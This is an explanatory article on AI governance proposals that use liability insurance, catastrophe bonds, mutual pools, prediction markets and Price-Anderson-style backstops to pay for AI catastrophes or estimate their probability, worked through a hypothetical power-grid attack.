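# Risk transfer and risk forecasting in AI governance proposals

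## Paying for harm and estimating its probability

Risk transfer is an arrangement, made before a loss, for someone else to bear its cost. Risk forecasting is estimating how probable a harm is, regardless of who would pay for it. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would spread the cost of an AI disaster through insurance policies, industry pools, bonds or government guarantees. Others would produce a probability estimate for regulators, companies and courts to act on, and several would use one market price for both purposes.

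Interest in these schemes has grown as ordinary insurers reduce their coverage of AI risks. US state commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect that the largest harms will require purpose-built institutions, which might include an insurer jointly owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

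### An attack on a power grid

AI-assisted attacks on power grids recur in this literature, for instance in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a proposal for AI catastrophe bonds. The most detailed cost estimate for such an attack, in *Business Blackout* (2015) by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, predates today's AI. In its hypothetical scenario, hired hackers plant malware in the control rooms of power plants in the northeastern United States, leave it dormant for months, then force 50 generators to overload and burn out. The attack cuts power to 93 million people across 15 states, including in New York City and Washington DC. Some areas have electricity again within a day, while others wait weeks.

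AI lowers the skill such a team needs. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that three of the ten models tested by the security company Frenos built attack plans against industrial systems in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Actual attacks on utilities in the summer of 2026 did much less damage than the scenario describes. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported boil-water advisories in some American towns and a four-day shutdown at one British power plant.

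Lloyd's estimated that the blackout would cost the US economy $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. It put insurance claims at $21.4 billion, rising to $71.1 billion, so insurers would cover about 9% of the loss, and a smaller share in the extreme case. They would pay power companies, firms that the power companies sue, businesses that lose power, businesses elsewhere whose suppliers lose power, homeowners whose frozen food spoils, and holders of specialty cover such as event cancellation. In the scenario, investigators never positively identify the attackers, which leaves no obvious culprit to sue. The researchers also tried to choose an event in which the federal government would not step in to cover the insurers. Most of the loss would therefore go uncompensated.

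Lloyd's said much less about how likely the blackout was. It placed the scenario "within the benchmark return period of 1:200 against which insurers must be resilient". Read literally, that means a probability of at least 1 in 200 in any given year, so the true figure could be 1 in 200 or 1 in 50. The same document describes the blackout as unlikely and disclaims any prediction. An insurer could plan its reserves around the dollar figures, but the 1:200 bound would not help a regulator find out whether the danger had doubled since last year.

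### Losses, premiums and people who cannot pay

Expected loss is the probability of a loss times its size, usually per year. If the chance of the blackout were exactly 1 in 200, the insurers' expected loss in the milder version would be 0.005 × $21.4 billion, or $107 million a year. For the whole economy it would be about $1.2 billion. A small chance of an enormous loss can have the same expected loss as a modest loss every year, but the two are very different for anyone who has to find $21.4 billion in a single month. Tail risk is the chance of a rare and very large loss.

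A premium is what a buyer pays for cover, and it normally exceeds the expected loss. In the simulation behind *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), the base premium adds charges for stress losses and expenses to the expected loss. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year on its AI catastrophe bonds and a yearly payment to investors of 10 to 14 percent, so mistaking the payment for the expected loss would overstate that loss by a factor of five to seven.

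A risk is uninsurable when private parties cannot or will not credibly promise to pay for it at a price buyers accept. Insurers have long judged new risks against the nine criteria of the Berliner framework, and CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of them outright: the maximum possible loss is too large, the frequency of losses is too uncertain, and insurers cannot see what their customers are doing with the technology. Because insurability depends on price and credibility, a risk can become insurable or uninsurable as capital and knowledge change. OpenAI can reportedly buy about $300 million of cover, so its exposure is currently insurable up to that amount but not much beyond it. The most extreme uninsurable harms are those that would leave nobody to make or receive a payment.

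The party that caused the harm may be no better able to pay than its insurers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes AI companies after a large enough catastrophe as "judgment-proof", meaning insolvent and unable to pay the full damages they owe. This limit on what a company can lose also weakens its incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could be liable for the whole $243 billion blackout, again at 1 chance in 200 a year. The expected cost to others is about $1.2 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected cost is $50 million a year. A purely self-interested firm would spend on safety as if the blackout were about one twenty-fourth as bad as it is. Compulsory insurance would require the firm to pay premiums in advance, while it still has money. Trout (2024), in *Liability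 and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends it for frontier developers, on the model of nuclear power, and the judgment-proof problem is one of the reasons.

### Either one without the other

Suppose five AI developers each pay a flat $10 million a year into a compensation fund. After ten years the fund holds $500 million, ignoring interest, and if the blackout happens it can start paying victims at once. Nobody has to estimate a probability to collect the levy or pay the claims. The fund would cover only about 2 percent of the insured claims in the milder Lloyd's scenario, and an administrator who wanted it to be adequate would need some idea of how large the loss could be, but not how likely it is.

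Ordinary insurance can come close to this. Trout, who works at a company that helps insurers price AI risk, concedes that insurers may fail to price individual AI systems accurately. He argues that they can still charge by company size, scale of deployment and economic sector, as cyber insurers have done profitably. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such a premium gives a developer little reason to be more careful, because care does not lower the premium, but does give it a reason to do less of the risky activity. This arrangement transfers risk and restrains developers somewhat, but it depends on insurers estimating total losses roughly correctly. An outsider could learn almost nothing from the premiums about whether one laboratory is more dangerous than another.

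It is just as easy to set up forecasting that doesn't compensate anyone for harm. A scoring rule pays forecasters according to how their stated probability compares with what happened. One standard version penalizes the squared difference between the two, counting the event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives the blackout a 0.5 percent chance for the coming year takes a penalty of 0.000025 if it doesn't happen and about 0.99 if it does. She does best, on average, by stating her true belief, but she pays nothing to the homeowner whose freezer thaws in a blackout.

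### Why proposals join them

The habit of combining risk transfer with forecasting comes largely from commodity markets. A futures contract sets a price today for something to be delivered later. A copper mine that sells futures locks in its selling price, and the buyer takes on the risk that copper gets cheaper. Traders on both sides put money behind their forecasts, so the contract's price also reflects what they know, and people who never trade futures can use it to price their own deals. *Modelling and Measuring Price Discovery in Commodity Markets* (Figuerola-Ferretti and Gonzalo, 2007) lists the two important contributions of futures markets as transferring risk and facilitating price discovery, which in general means finding an asset's lasting value despite short-term price noise. Congress has written the same two functions into law. The U.S. Code's *Findings and purpose* (2023) for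 commodity exchanges bases the public interest on "managing and assuming price risks, discovering prices" and spreading price information.

Economists also separate risk transfer from forecasting. *On the Qualitative Properties of Futures Market Equilibrium* begins with both roles, then studies only risk sharing. The theory permits this: if every trader already has the same information, traders learn nothing from the price, but the contract still moves the risk from the mine to the buyer.

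Nor does discovery come automatically with a contract. Garbade and Silber (1983), in *Price Movements and Price Discovery in Futures and Cash Markets*, modeled how a futures market and the cash market for the same commodity learn from each other. With N_F participants in futures and N_S in the cash market, the futures market's share of price discovery in their model is

N_F / (N_S + N_F)

so the busier market leads. In their data about 75 percent of new information reached futures prices first, by Figuerola-Ferretti and Gonzalo's account. Those two economists then looked at five metals on the London Metal Exchange. Futures prices led for aluminium, copper, nickel and zinc. For lead, which had the least traded contract, the cash price led.

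A contract on an AI catastrophe would presumably start with far fewer traders than lead futures have, and it would have no cash market beside it. Daily cash trades in copper quickly correct a mistaken futures price, but a contract on a 1-in-200-year event may run for decades before anything happens that could show its price was wrong.

Writers on AI also pair paying for harm with estimating its probability. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurance can encourage more accurate assessment of AI risk by pricing and transferring it. The bonds in the AI Frontiers proposal would pay for covered losses and also give reinsurers a "price-discovery tool". Whoever must pay for a loss does have a reason to find out how likely it is. Trout's best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about 1 serious incident in 400 reactor years, which was the right order of magnitude,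 while the figure in a government report of the time was 1 in 20,000. But the incentive to estimate well does not extend to sharing the estimate, and the premium an insurer charges is not the same as its estimate.

According to the AI Frontiers proposal, even a failed sale would be evidence, because a lack of buyers at plausible prices would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That is possible, but buyers might equally have disliked the contract. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) blames the absence of AI catastrophe bonds on the lack of an accepted trigger, the contract's definition of the event that releases payment. Investors who cannot tell when they would lose their money have good reason not to buy, however small they think the danger is.

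### Three questions for any proposal

What changes hands if the harm occurs? What number is published if it does not? And who supplied that number?

The question about money tests for risk transfer. It helps to trace the money to its final recipient, because a payment between two traders does not help the people in the blackout. The question about the number tests for forecasting. It covers years without a disaster because nearly all years are like that, and a forecast has to be useful before a disaster happens.

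Of the three questions, who supplied the number is the easiest to skip. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) criticizes earlier legal and policy work on AI risk transfer for treating "the loss model as external to the contract", which means that someone outside the deal is supposed to supply the probabilities. In the AI Frontiers proposal, for example, the writers estimated the 2 percent expected loss themselves. If a bond were priced using that figure and investors accepted it without checking, the price would partly reflect the writers' assumption rather than the market's own judgment.

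The table puts the questions to the main kinds of arrangement in their usual form. Individual proposals vary.

| Arrangement | What changes hands if the harm occurs | What number is published if it does not | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The insurer pays victims for the developer, up to a limit | Usually none; the premium stays private | Underwriters |
| Industry pools | Members' joint funds pay claims | Usually none beyond the members' contributions | The pool's managers |
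| Government backstops | The state pays losses above a set level | Often none | Officials, if anyone |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors' money goes to the issuer's cover | An expected loss and a spread | A modeling firm; investors |
| Prediction markets | Losing traders pay winning traders; victims get nothing | A market price, read as a probability | Traders |
| Scenario exercises | Nothing | A loss estimate, seldom a probability | The scenario's designers |
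| Damages or fees based on estimates | Often nothing new; the developer has paid already | The estimate behind the charge, if the authority discloses it | A court, regulator or forecasters |

Where the third column lists "None", someone may still have made an estimate. An insurer may have a careful one, but a regulator learns nothing from it if only the insurer and its customer see it. Catastrophe bonds, by contrast, come with two public numbers. A modeling firm estimates the expected loss, and investors set the spread, which is the yearly payment above the safe interest rate. If investors simply mark up the modeling firm's figure, the spread is a price for bearing the risk and adds no new forecast.

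## What the price of a rare loss contains

### One dollar if the disaster happens

The simplest contract on a disaster pays 1 dollar if it happens within a year and nothing otherwise. Suppose an investor can buy this claim today for q dollars. She collects only if the disaster happens, which has probability p, and only if the seller then pays, which has probability r. A dollar in the middle of a disaster may be worth more to her than a dollar now, because she will be poorer and need it more. Call that relative value m. She also has to wait for the money, so she multiplies by a discount factor d, a little below 1. What she gives up equals what she expects to get when

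q = d × p × m × r

She would buy more claims at a lower price and sell at a higher one, so trading pushes the price toward what people like her think a claim is worth. If the power-grid blackout has a probability of 1 in 200, the discount factor is 0.96, a dollar is worth three times as much after the attack, and there is a 90 percent chance that the seller pays, the claim costs about 1.3 cents. Someone who read that price as a probability would put the chance of a blackout at 1 in 77.

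Only p is a forecast. The size of m depends on how badly the disaster hurts the people who trade. In a common textbook model, the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to her spending, so m = 3 means that the disaster has cut her spending by two thirds. If she is more cautious, and the value is inversely proportional to the cube of her spending, a cut of 31 percent is enough to make m = 3. Lloyd's milder blackout would cost about 1 percent of annual US output. For an investor with holdings across the whole economy, m would barely exceed 1, but for a utility in the northeast it could be very large.

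Now take a claim that trades at 6 cents and ignore discounting. All of these combinations fit the price exactly:

| Value of a dollar in the disaster, relative to now | Chance that the seller pays | Probability of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6% |
| 3 | 100% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 50% | 4% |

Economists call this an identification problem, because three unknown numbers cannot be worked out from one observed number. Heavier trading would make the 6 cents more reliable as a price, but it would not show which row is true. The chance of payment is especially hard to judge from ordinary years, since an insurer that always pays its small claims may still go bankrupt when the rare loss occurs. Catastrophe bonds largely avoid that problem because the investors' money is held in trust from the start.

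If a disaster would leave nobody to pay the claim, or nothing worth buying, then r or m is zero and the claim is worth nothing, whether the disaster's probability is one in a million or nine in ten. Because the price then gives no information about the probability, some proposals use bets that settle before the disaster.

People routinely read prediction market prices as probabilities, and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* gives some support for this. In a broad class of models, prices are usually close to the traders' average belief, and the gap depends on how much traders dislike risk and how far their beliefs differ. This support may not extend to bets on a catastrophe, which would leave most traders poorer whether or not they had bet on it. An election or a football match has little effect on most traders' wealth apart from the bet itself.

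Real disaster contracts have the same problem. In *An Application of Geometric Riemannian Pricing Algorithm for Valuing Catastrophe Bonds*, Safarveisi (2026) assumes that investors may price an earthquake bond as if earthquakes were more frequent or more damaging than they are. The paper proves that the bond's price depends almost entirely on the rate at which it would trigger after both adjustments, so no number of price quotes can separate the two. Safarveisi fitted the model to 18 quarterly quotes for an actual bond, Golden State Re II, between 2014 and 2018. The adjusted trigger rate was 6.6 to 10.5 times the modeled rate at most dates, and 18 times at the end of 2015. Calculating those ratios requires an outside estimate of how often earthquakes happen, because the prices supply only the adjusted rate.

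### Expected loss plus a loading

Insurers usually write the same thing as a sum:

premium = expected loss + risk loading

In the table's row with triple weight and certain payment, the 6 cents consist of 2 cents of expected loss and 4 cents of loading. Real loadings also cover things the one-dollar formula leaves out, and for very rare losses the most important of these is often the cost of capital. An investor who puts $100 million into a catastrophe bond can lose all of it, however small the odds. Suppose she wants an extra 3 percent a year, or $3 million, for putting it at risk. If the chance of losing everything is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $500,000 and she charges $3.5 million. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to $100,000 but she still charges $3.1 million, so a fivefold drop in the risk lowers the price by only about a ninth.

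Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, found a pattern like this in 115 bonds issued between 1998 and 2008, each covering one kind of disaster. People in the market like to quote a multiple, the spread divided by the expected loss, but no single multiple fitted the data, because it was high for rare losses and low for common ones. A straight line did much better. For American windstorms it was

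spread = 3.33% + 2.40 × expected loss

so a bond with an expected loss of 1 percent would pay 5.7 percent, a multiple of 5.7, while one with an expected loss of 5 percent would pay 15.3 percent, a multiple of only about 3.

Bodoff and Gan interpret the constant as the return that investors want on their capital, which depends on what else they own. Hurricanes in the United States and earthquakes in California account for so much of the market that one event can hit many bonds in the same portfolio. Those two risks had constants of 3.33 and 3.78 percent, compared with 1.61 percent for European wind and 2.28 percent for Japanese earthquakes. For a wind bond with an expected loss of 1 percent, their combined model gives a spread of 5.9 percent in a zone that investors cover heavily and 3.6 percent in one they seldom cover. The difference pays investors for the greater correlation with their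 other bonds.

A loading is also higher when losses are correlated with share prices and the wider economy. This adds little to the loading on hurricane bonds, since storms rarely move the stock market. An AI catastrophe might well move it, especially if it led governments to shut down products on which large technology companies depend. Because investors could then lose money on the bond and their shares at the same time, they would want a higher return for holding the bond.

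The slope of 2.40 is harder to explain. If investors only added a return on capital to the modeled loss, the slope would be 1. Bodoff and Gan conjecture that the excess is a charge for uncertainty, because the modeling firm's expected loss is only an estimate. They also discuss a suggestion from research on corporate bonds that investors have their own estimates, which differ from the published ones. In that case, part of the apparent loading is a forecast. An investor who accepts the modeling firm's probability but worries that it might be badly wrong could ask for the same spread as one who thinks the true probability is double.

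Investors also charge more when an investment is hard to sell. In an article for Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), the investment manager Twelve Securis says that private catastrophe deals can offer higher expected returns than tradable bonds, generally in exchange for more risk, less liquidity or both. After a disaster, investors' money can also stay locked up past the planned end date while claims are settled. An AI catastrophe bond would probably be hard to sell at first, and disputes over what an AI system had caused could keep the money locked up for a long time.

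The price also includes fees for lawyers, brokers and modelers. These are mostly fixed, so they are proportionally larger on small deals. If a three-year, $20 million bond cost $1 million to set up, the setup cost would equal 1.7 percent of the cover a year, more than three times the expected loss on a 1-in-200 event.

### What insurers charge for a vague probability

Ambiguity is doubt about the probability of a loss, as when experts disagree about it. Researchers can study it more directly than the rest of the loading, because in an experiment they can give insurers a probability and see how much they add to the premium. In the standard economic model, as *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* describes it, an insurer cares only about expected profit, so it should charge the same premium whether a 1 percent probability is firm or vague.

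Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report three mail surveys in which professionals charged more for the vague one. In the survey of actuaries, 463 people replied. One task was to price a warranty on a computer component that costs $100 to repair, for 100,000 units. In the version closest to a catastrophe, either every unit fails or none does. Median prices per $100 of cover were:

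| Stated probability | Firm probability | Vague probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $12.50 | $25.00 |

At a stated probability of 1 percent, the median price for the vague risk would be fair only if the true probability were 11.1 percent. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the markup fell from tenfold to twofold as the loss became more likely. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, had already found that aversion to ambiguity weakened as losses became more likely, and that people pricing as firms showed more of it than people pricing as consumers. If that holds for AI, the charge for ambiguity will be largest relative to the expected loss for the rare disasters whose probability regulators most want to know.

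Underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, returned 171 questionnaires from 43 companies. Some underwriters priced cover for an underground tank of toxic chemicals with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million leak, an expected loss of $10,000. They asked for about $17,500 when experts agreed on the probability and $27,000 when experts disagreed. When the size of the loss was uncertain as well, they asked for $32,300.

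Only 9 percent of the reinsurers, who insure other insurers, replied to the survey. For a defective product with a 1-in-200 chance of a loss, their answers imply a price roughly two thirds higher when the probability was vague. The researchers' interviews with some of the reinsurers may be more useful than the survey. Reinsurers said they would probably still write a policy when experts disagreed, perhaps at a higher price. But if they suspected they were missing an important fact, they tended to refuse at any price, which leaves an observer no price to interpret. Six actuaries had also returned their questionnaires with a refusal, and all six had received vague probabilities.

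Insurers can also adjust a premium for the same uncertainty more than once. One actuary, pricing a vague 1 percent chance of losing $100,000, started with the expected loss of $1,000, multiplied it by 100/70 and rounded the result to $1,450. An underwriter who doesn't know that this figure already includes an adjustment may add another. For this reason, Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that insurers ask actuaries to disclose their adjustments.

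A later experiment, reported in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011), gave insurers more precise information. It asked 80 professionals at American insurers to price cover for $100,000 claims from floods, hurricanes and house fires. Some were told that two modeling firms both estimated the probability at 1 percent. Others were told that both firms gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent, or that one firm estimated 0.5 percent and the other 2 percent. Compared with the agreed 1 percent estimate, average premiums for one year of cover were 25 percent higher when both firms gave the range and 30 percent higher when they disagreed.

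However, the plain average of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer who used that average would also charge 25 percent more, even without disliking ambiguity. The researchers had chosen 1 percent because it is the geometric mean. They checked for this problem by subtracting the expected loss at the plain average, and still found a significantly higher charge under ambiguity. But the paper gives that expected loss as $1,125 when it should be $1,250. If the lower figure was used in the calculation, they subtracted too little and overstated the extra charge. The median premiums are better evidence because they rose by 50 to 92.5 percent, more than averaging can explain.

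Insurers probably do charge extra for uncertainty, but the amount varies greatly with how researchers pose the question. The insurers in these studies were quoting prices for hypothetical policies, and in a real market a competitor less worried about uncertainty could undercut them. Even when the studies stated the probabilities, it took some work to separate what the insurers believed about the risk from what they added for uncertainty.

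### Working backwards from a spread

Suppose an AI catastrophe bond pays a spread of 12 percent, in the middle of the range of yearly payments that AI Frontiers expects. To recover the expected loss, a regulator would divide the spread by a multiple:

- 12% ÷ 2.13 = 5.6%
- 12% ÷ 5 = 2.4%
- 12% ÷ 11 = 1.1%

If the disaster would wipe out the whole bond, the expected loss equals the yearly probability of a disaster, so these figures mean roughly one disaster in 18, 42 or 92 years. The probability is higher than the expected loss if a typical disaster would take only part of the investors' money.

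All three multiples are realistic. The average for new bonds was 2.29 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis, a trade publication for this market. It has also reported multiples from about 5 to 11 on bonds that cover cyberattacks. Cyber bonds are probably the closest existing equivalent of an AI bond, and they show how far off an estimate of expected loss can be when it is calculated from the spread. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded* reports that three bonds the insurer Beazley issued in 2024 paid an average spread of 12.25 percent on a modeled expected loss of 1.15 percent. Dividing that spread by 2.44, the average multiple across all catastrophe bonds in late 2025, would have given an expected loss of 5 percent, more than four times the modeled figure.

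### What would reveal the probability

If the loading were known, one could subtract it from the spread to get the expected loss. Analysts estimate the loading for hurricanes by comparing spreads with the expected losses from a storm model. Nobody has a comparable model of AI catastrophes, so the loading would have to be taken from some other risk. The choice of risk makes a large difference even among natural disasters. With the lines that Bodoff and Gan fitted, a spread of 12 percent implies an expected loss of 3.6 percent if investors price the bond like American wind risk and 5.6 percent if they price it like Californian earthquake risk.

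Many similar contracts would also help, since one could compare what investors received with what they lost over time. Catastrophe bonds have a long enough record for this comparison. Artemis reports that their losses have averaged 0.84 percent a year, which is below the modeled expected loss. A single AI contract would provide little evidence. Ten years without a disaster would barely distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 50, because the probability of such a run is 95 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second. A hundred contracts would provide evidence much faster if they were independent, but one failure in a widely used model might trigger most of them together.

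Prices of similar contracts can be informative even before any losses occur. Suppose two claims differ only in which AI developer causes the disaster, and one trades at 6 cents and the other at 3. If the sellers are equally reliable and a dollar would be worth the same in either disaster, d, m and r cancel out, and the first developer is twice as likely to cause a disaster, whatever the absolute probabilities are. This relative risk is probably the most useful thing a regulator could learn from such prices, but the price ratio misstates it if each price includes a flat charge for capital. If that charge is 2 cents, the remaining 4 cents and 1 cent imply that the first developer is four times as likely to cause a disaster.

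If the price of a claim rises from 6 cents to 9 and the loading stays in proportion, the loading cancels out here too, and the probability has risen by half. But loadings change a great deal. In the year to the end of August 2026, according to Artemis, the average spread on catastrophe bonds fell from 6.07 to 5.05 percent while their modeled expected loss rose from 2.24 to 2.50 percent. Anyone who treated the spread as a forecast would have concluded that the bonds had become about 17 percent safer, when according to the models they had become about 12 percent riskier. Spreads kept falling in October and reached their lowest level since 2017 (Evans 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*).

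Looking at shorter periods removes some of this problem. The amount of money available for catastrophe bonds changes little in a day, so a jump in the price of an AI claim within hours of a serious incident would more likely reflect news about the danger. But the incident might also frighten investors into demanding a larger loading. Bodoff and Gan found that the extra spread for crowded zones averaged 1.28 percentage points over the whole period but was 2.31 in 2006 and 2007, when prices were high after Hurricane Katrina. The slope for wind hardly differed in those years. Investors wanted more for the use of their capital, on top of whatever the modeling firms had added to their estimates of the danger.

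## Liability insurance, industry pools and government backstops

### AI cover in 2026

Insurers do not separately price most of the AI risk they bear. They bear it through silent coverage, meaning policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or general liability that cover AI by default because they never mention it. As of March 2026, silent coverage accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. If an accountant's AI agent files a false tax return, for example, the accountant may have a valid claim on a policy priced for human accountants.

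Insurers are now closing that gap with exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued an optional exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, CSIS reports. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could void the cover by alleging that AI played a part. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but has no current plans to do so. In July the Office confirmed it was drafting a further exclusion for AI agents.

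In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, matched 14 AI risks against eight kinds of corporate policy. It listed cover as available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. The 90 exclusions overstate how much cover companies have lost, because many of them have little to do with AI. For example, only a specialist policy covers patent infringement, whether or not AI is involved.

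A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured particular AI systems, paying customers if a system's error rate exceeds an agreed level. Armilla covers hallucinations and underperformance up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in coverage. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not the many businesses that use someone else's.

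Frontier developers need much more coverage. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Anthropic submitted that filing, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October for its planned stock market listing. In it, Anthropic warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence about the danger itself, though it is good evidence about the insurance market.

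OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. The group still bears the losses unless the captive buys reinsurance. Developers can also shift losses to customers by contract, without paying a premium. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the customer's fees from the previous 12 months, so a hospital or bank that suffers a larger loss must bear the rest. Intellectual property claims are an exception, because the large developers promise to protect their customers against them.

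### How an insurer could set the premium

Trout and colleagues propose this formula for companies that use AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose the average failure costs $200,000, an agent fails once in a million tasks, and the company runs 5 million tasks a year. The expected loss is $1 million. The insurer then multiplies this by 0.8 because the system has good safeguards, by 1.5 because the company is a bank, and by 1.25 because one fault might hit many policyholders at once. That gives $1.5 million, and with a 10 percent profit margin the premium is about $1.67 million.

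The probability would come from tests rather than past claims. Testers would run the agent through realistic tasks and count its failures, then attack it to find out how bad a failure could get. Safer customers would pay less, as they do in other lines of insurance. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security.

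This could forecast ordinary failures fairly well, but it would be much less useful for forecasting catastrophes, which enter the formula mainly through the accumulation factor. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, and testing one bank's agent cannot show how often a fault in the underlying model will affect thousands of firms at once. Trout and colleagues concede that uncertainty is greatest for such simultaneous failures.

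Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance and publishes a safety standard for AI agents, so it would profit if insurers adopted this approach. The report discloses AIUC's interest in the standard, and the report's many co-authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### A tower of cover, and a mutual

Large buyers of insurance usually stack policies in a tower, where one insurer pays the first losses up to a limit, another pays above that limit, and so on. Trout and colleagues think that towers for companies using AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030. For catastrophes caused by frontier AI, they sketch a separate tower with private insurers at the bottom and the government at the top. Catastrophe bonds and a mutual owned by the AI developers would add capacity. They give no premiums for the layers, and the layers' proportions are only illustrative.

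They expect private markets to withstand a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions, though with some strain. The $21.4 billion of insurance claims in the milder Lloyd's blackout would be around that level, while the full $243 billion would be far above it.

In a mutual, developers would insure one another and pay premiums based on their riskiness and level of activity. Trout prefers this to captives because no single member would control the board, and a mutual could refuse to cover a reckless member on the usual terms. He suggests that if developers won't form a mutual, the government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it jointly. The American nuclear power industry has both a mutual and a joint insurance pool.

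The longest precedent is in shipping, where British shipowners founded the first mutual liability club in 1855, the year after a new law exposed them to claims that ordinary insurers did not want. Today 12 clubs cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026). Each club pays its members' claims up to $10 million, and all 12 share larger ones. They jointly buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion per claim, and a further agreement among the clubs raises the ceiling to about $9 billion.

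Afroze proposes similar AI pools for finance, health care and human resources. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as 10,000 AI-assisted employment decisions a year, so that safe companies could not stay out and leave the pool with the dangerous ones. A sector's pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would pay the rest. Victims would not have to prove fault, but the pool could recover the money from a member that had broken the rules.

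Members would pay according to a published formula based on their safety practices and the scale of their AI use. Outsiders could learn from the formula which practices earn a discount, but not how likely a claim is.

Members of an AI pool may all depend on the same model, so they could suffer losses together more often than shipowners, whose ships seldom sink at the same time. A mutual of frontier developers would also have very few members. If five of them split the $243 billion cost of the blackout equally, each would owe almost $49 billion, and an event that large would probably hurt all their businesses at once. Such a mutual could be useful for losses that would ruin one developer but not all five. For larger losses, it would only move the cost between companies that cannot pay.

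### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power at a price utilities could pay. Trout and colleagues recommend the act as a model for AI. They describe three layers of coverage, with about $500 million from insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry, and the government above that. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the industry's maximum contribution to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the industry layer to roughly $15 billion for 95 reactors.

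| Layer | Size | Who pays | How the charge is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million | Nuclear insurers | A yearly premium, which varies with the plant |
| Industry layer | About $15 billion | All reactor operators | A bill after an accident, with the same maximum for every reactor |
| Above both | No fixed sum | Whoever Congress decides | No charge in advance |

Operators pay nothing into the industry layer until an accident at one plant causes more than $500 million of damage. Every operator then contributes, including those whose plants had no problems. The maximum contribution is the same for every reactor, so nobody has to estimate which reactors are dangerous. The law caps the industry's liability at the sum of the two lower layers. Above that cap, in the government backstop layer, the law commits Congress to consider further compensation but doesn't promise an amount.

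Originally the government's part was a definite promise of up to $500 million, on top of $60 million from private insurers. In return each operator paid a yearly indemnity fee:

fee = $30 × thermal capacity in megawatts

At $30 per megawatt, a reactor with a capacity of 3,000 megawatts paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. The fee was not based on a forecast of accidents, even though dividing it by the cover gives 0.018 percent, equivalent to one ruinous accident in about 5,600 years. The only judgment about risk behind the fee was that larger reactors should pay more. A badly run plant paid the same as a well-run plant of equal size. If engineers had discovered that meltdowns were ten times as likely as they had thought, the rate would have stayed the same until someone changed the law.

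The fee still allowed utilities to build plants and gave the public a claim on more money than private insurers would provide, without anyone having to settle how often reactors melt down. According to Trout and colleagues, the system has made the government a modest profit. The fee may still have been too low, because almost any fee for covering a rare disaster makes money until the disaster happens.

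*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also proposes a version of Price-Anderson for AI. CSIS supports preparing a federal backstop too, but points out that a reactor is in a known place and has one regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies. Officials would therefore find it much harder to decide whether a covered event had happened and who should pay the first layer. The nearest equivalent to a reactor's capacity might be the computing power a developer uses to train its models. A flat fee on computing power would be as easy to collect as the nuclear fee, but it would be no better a measure of the danger.

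### Sending the bill to competitors

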